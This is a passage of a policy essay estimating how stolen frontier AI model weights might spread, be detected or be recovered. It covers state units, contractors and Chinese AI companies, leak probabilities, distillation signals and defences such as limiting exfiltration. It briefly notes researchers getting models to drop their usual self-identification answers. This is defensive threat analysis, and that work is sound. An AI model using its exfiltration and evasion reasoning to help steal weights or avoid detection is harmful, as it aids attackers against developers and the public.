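### A theft by a contractor

A contractor would find it harder to steal the weights in the first place. RAND groups attackers by their resources. By Dean's account of these groups, a leading criminal group or industrial spy might have about ten experienced people and up to $1 million, while an ordinary operation by a capable intelligence agency might have about 100 people, up to $10 million and a year to work. i-Soon had enough staff for the larger operation at its peak, but it paid many of its hackers very little. A company like that would more likely supply one part of a state operation, such as a way into the network, than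 carry out the whole theft. AI hacking tools could reduce a contractor's disadvantage.

If a contractor did get the file, it could sell copies to several ministries, to an AI company or to a buyer abroad, leaving perhaps three to ten custodians. The chance that someone outside the Chinese state buys a copy within two years might be as high as one in three, since Yin and Zhou allegedly had customers without known government ties. Publication is less likely, perhaps 15%, because a seller earns nothing from a free download and the MSS would want to find out who leaked the file.

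Leaks from contractors have so far revealed mostly paperwork, so the first sign of a theft would more likely be a price list or an argument between employees that mentions an American model than the model itself.

### A theft for an AI company

If the government wanted to help its AI industry, it might give the weights to between one and five companies. Some of their engineers would need access to the whole file to adapt the model and study its structure.

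The chance of a public leak within two years is perhaps 10%. Chinese companies that received the stolen weights would have strong commercial reasons to guard them, but news of the theft could spread through conversation even if nobody copied the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered exploiting human weaknesses, such as careless talk, one of the most practical ways for any kind of attacker to learn an AI company's secrets. The same weaknesses could expose the companies that received the weights.

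Some of the stolen model's abilities would more likely than not appear in a Chinese product within two years, possibly in a model anyone could download.

| Thief | Likely custodians | Chance that anyone can download the stolen weights within two years | What outsiders would probably see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence or military unit | One to three | About 5% | Nothing, or better hacking with no clear cause |
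| Contractor | Three to ten, including customers | About 15% | Leaked contracts or chats, or rumours of a sale |
| AI company with state backing | One to five | About 10% | A strong new Chinese model |

These percentages are judgements, roughly equal to what the formula gives at a yearly risk of 2% per custodian. The contractor's figure is towards the low end of its range because selling or publishing a state's secret is so dangerous.

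### How long would the theft matter?

Experts disagree about how much a thief would gain. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a rival who stole weights could wipe out years of technological advantage and worsen the race between countries. Nevo also thought a theft might put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

The pace of AI research makes a gain of years seem unlikely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace continued, a rival could train an equally good model two years after a theft with about an eighth of the original computing power. The theft would then have given little lasting advantage to a thief who only wanted a good chatbot.

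A thief can use a stolen model that speeds up AI research to build the next model. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China could increase its research speed by nearly 50% by stealing a model called Agent-1. Six months at that speed would produce almost nine months' worth of research, and China would keep the extra progress after Agent-1 was out of date.

Nevo was most worried about misuse. A model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer releases a better one. On that view, a leak to criminals would be serious even two years after the theft.

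### What could reveal a secret holder?

Developers probably could not test a stolen model that an intelligence unit ran on isolated computers. They would have a better chance if a company sold access to the model, but the results might be ambiguous. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes how a team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got past Chinese models' usual answers about who made them. Qwen-Max then identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said OpenAI had created it.

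Those answers are consistent with distillation, whether through ordinary access to the model or from a stolen copy of it. A model trained on web pages full of chatbot conversations might also give them.

An unexplained jump in ability is also hard to interpret, since good research, smuggled chips or distillation could all produce one. The strongest sign of stolen weights would be a foreign model with the particular skills and mistakes of an American model that no customer had ever used. Ordinary distillation could not explain the match, because the foreign developer would have had no answers to copy, but stolen training methods still might.

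Distillation also leaves evidence on American servers, while running a stolen model in China would not. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service.

Insiders are probably the best hope of learning about a theft. Dean assumes that at most about 1% of the staff with access to the Chinese project's main secrets would be passing information to the other side. He expects that group to peak at roughly 1,000 people, so this would mean at most about ten informants. He also expects China to remove the last of them by May 2027, after it cuts access and watches its staff more closely. A government that wants to learn about a theft from an insider may therefore have to recruit that person before the theft.

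Dean expects the US government to discover the theft within a month. Model weights are a very large file, so copying them is easier to spot than reading a few secret documents. But a month seems optimistic if the thief is patient. Nevo described how Russian spies hid a back door in updates to software made by SolarWinds and then had about 14 months of undetected access to their targets. More than 200 organisations were affected, including FireEye, a security firm that specialised in detecting intruders.

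Even if American intelligence found out, the public might not, because a government with a source inside a Chinese AI project would have good reason to say nothing.

### Silence after a break-in

An AI company that finds an intruder in its network may be tempted to relax if its model has not appeared online a year or two later. That would be a mistake. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the intruder copied the weights. Suppose also that stolen weights have a 13% chance of surfacing within two years, the upper limit from the longer count. After two years of silence, the chance that the intruder has the weights is

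(0.10 × 0.87) / (0.10 × 0.87 + 0.90) ≈ 9%.

The silence has lowered the estimate by only about one percentage point. Checks inside the company's own network would be much stronger evidence, though they can also miss a theft. SecurityWeek noted that a skilled attacker can copy weights and leave without changing the original file. Participants in discussions described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also worried that many AI companies' security was still closer to that of a start-up or a university, which left them open to break-ins that nobody would detect.

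A state that steals model weights and keeps them secret does less harm than a leak in one important way: criminals and terrorists do not get the model. But the danger from the state itself is at least as great as after a leak, because it has full use of the model, nobody can monitor what it does with it, and no other country gains the same advantage. A security plan that measures harm by whether the weights appear online would miss this danger.

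### Could anyone get the weights back?

The OPM case suggests that a victim is unlikely to recover stolen weights. Two months after OPM discovered the breach, the Obama administration believed that the thieves had already made multiple backup copies, some of them offline, according to Bridis. If American hackers had found and corrupted one copy, they would have achieved almost nothing.

Stolen weights are no easier to recover than stolen databases, since the thief needs only one surviving copy. Sabotaging data centres might still slow the thief down, because they are much harder to hide than a hard drive. But modest use takes little computing. In 2024 RAND estimated that running a large model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under 70 cents for 100,000 words.

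A developer whose model weights are stolen can try to make the stolen copy less useful. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use its own copy to find the same flaws and get them fixed before the thief exploits them. It could do the same for weaknesses in encryption, although replacing encryption across the internet takes years. OPM had no such option, since it could not change its employees' fingerprints or relatives. These fixes would not help against a government that used the model to read its citizens' messages.

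Such a response has to start quickly, so companies and governments should agree in advance whom to warn and which systems to check first. RAND's 2024 study described planning for harm after a theft as important but outside its scope. This planning deserves more attention because many experts expect a theft. In anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops, Dean found strong agreement that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Attendees may be unusually worried about theft, but they also know the defences better than most people.

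Preventing the theft is still far better than responding to it. Companies can let fewer people read the weights and limit how fast data can leave their buildings. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a stronger design, meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, that includes hardware that lets data pass in only one direction.

These measures can be worthwhile even if they only slow a thief down, because a company that notices the theft halfway through can still prevent most of the harm. As *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes, part of a model is worth far less than the whole, so a thief working over a network has to avoid detection until the transfer is finished. By contrast, half of OPM's files would still have exposed about 11 million people.
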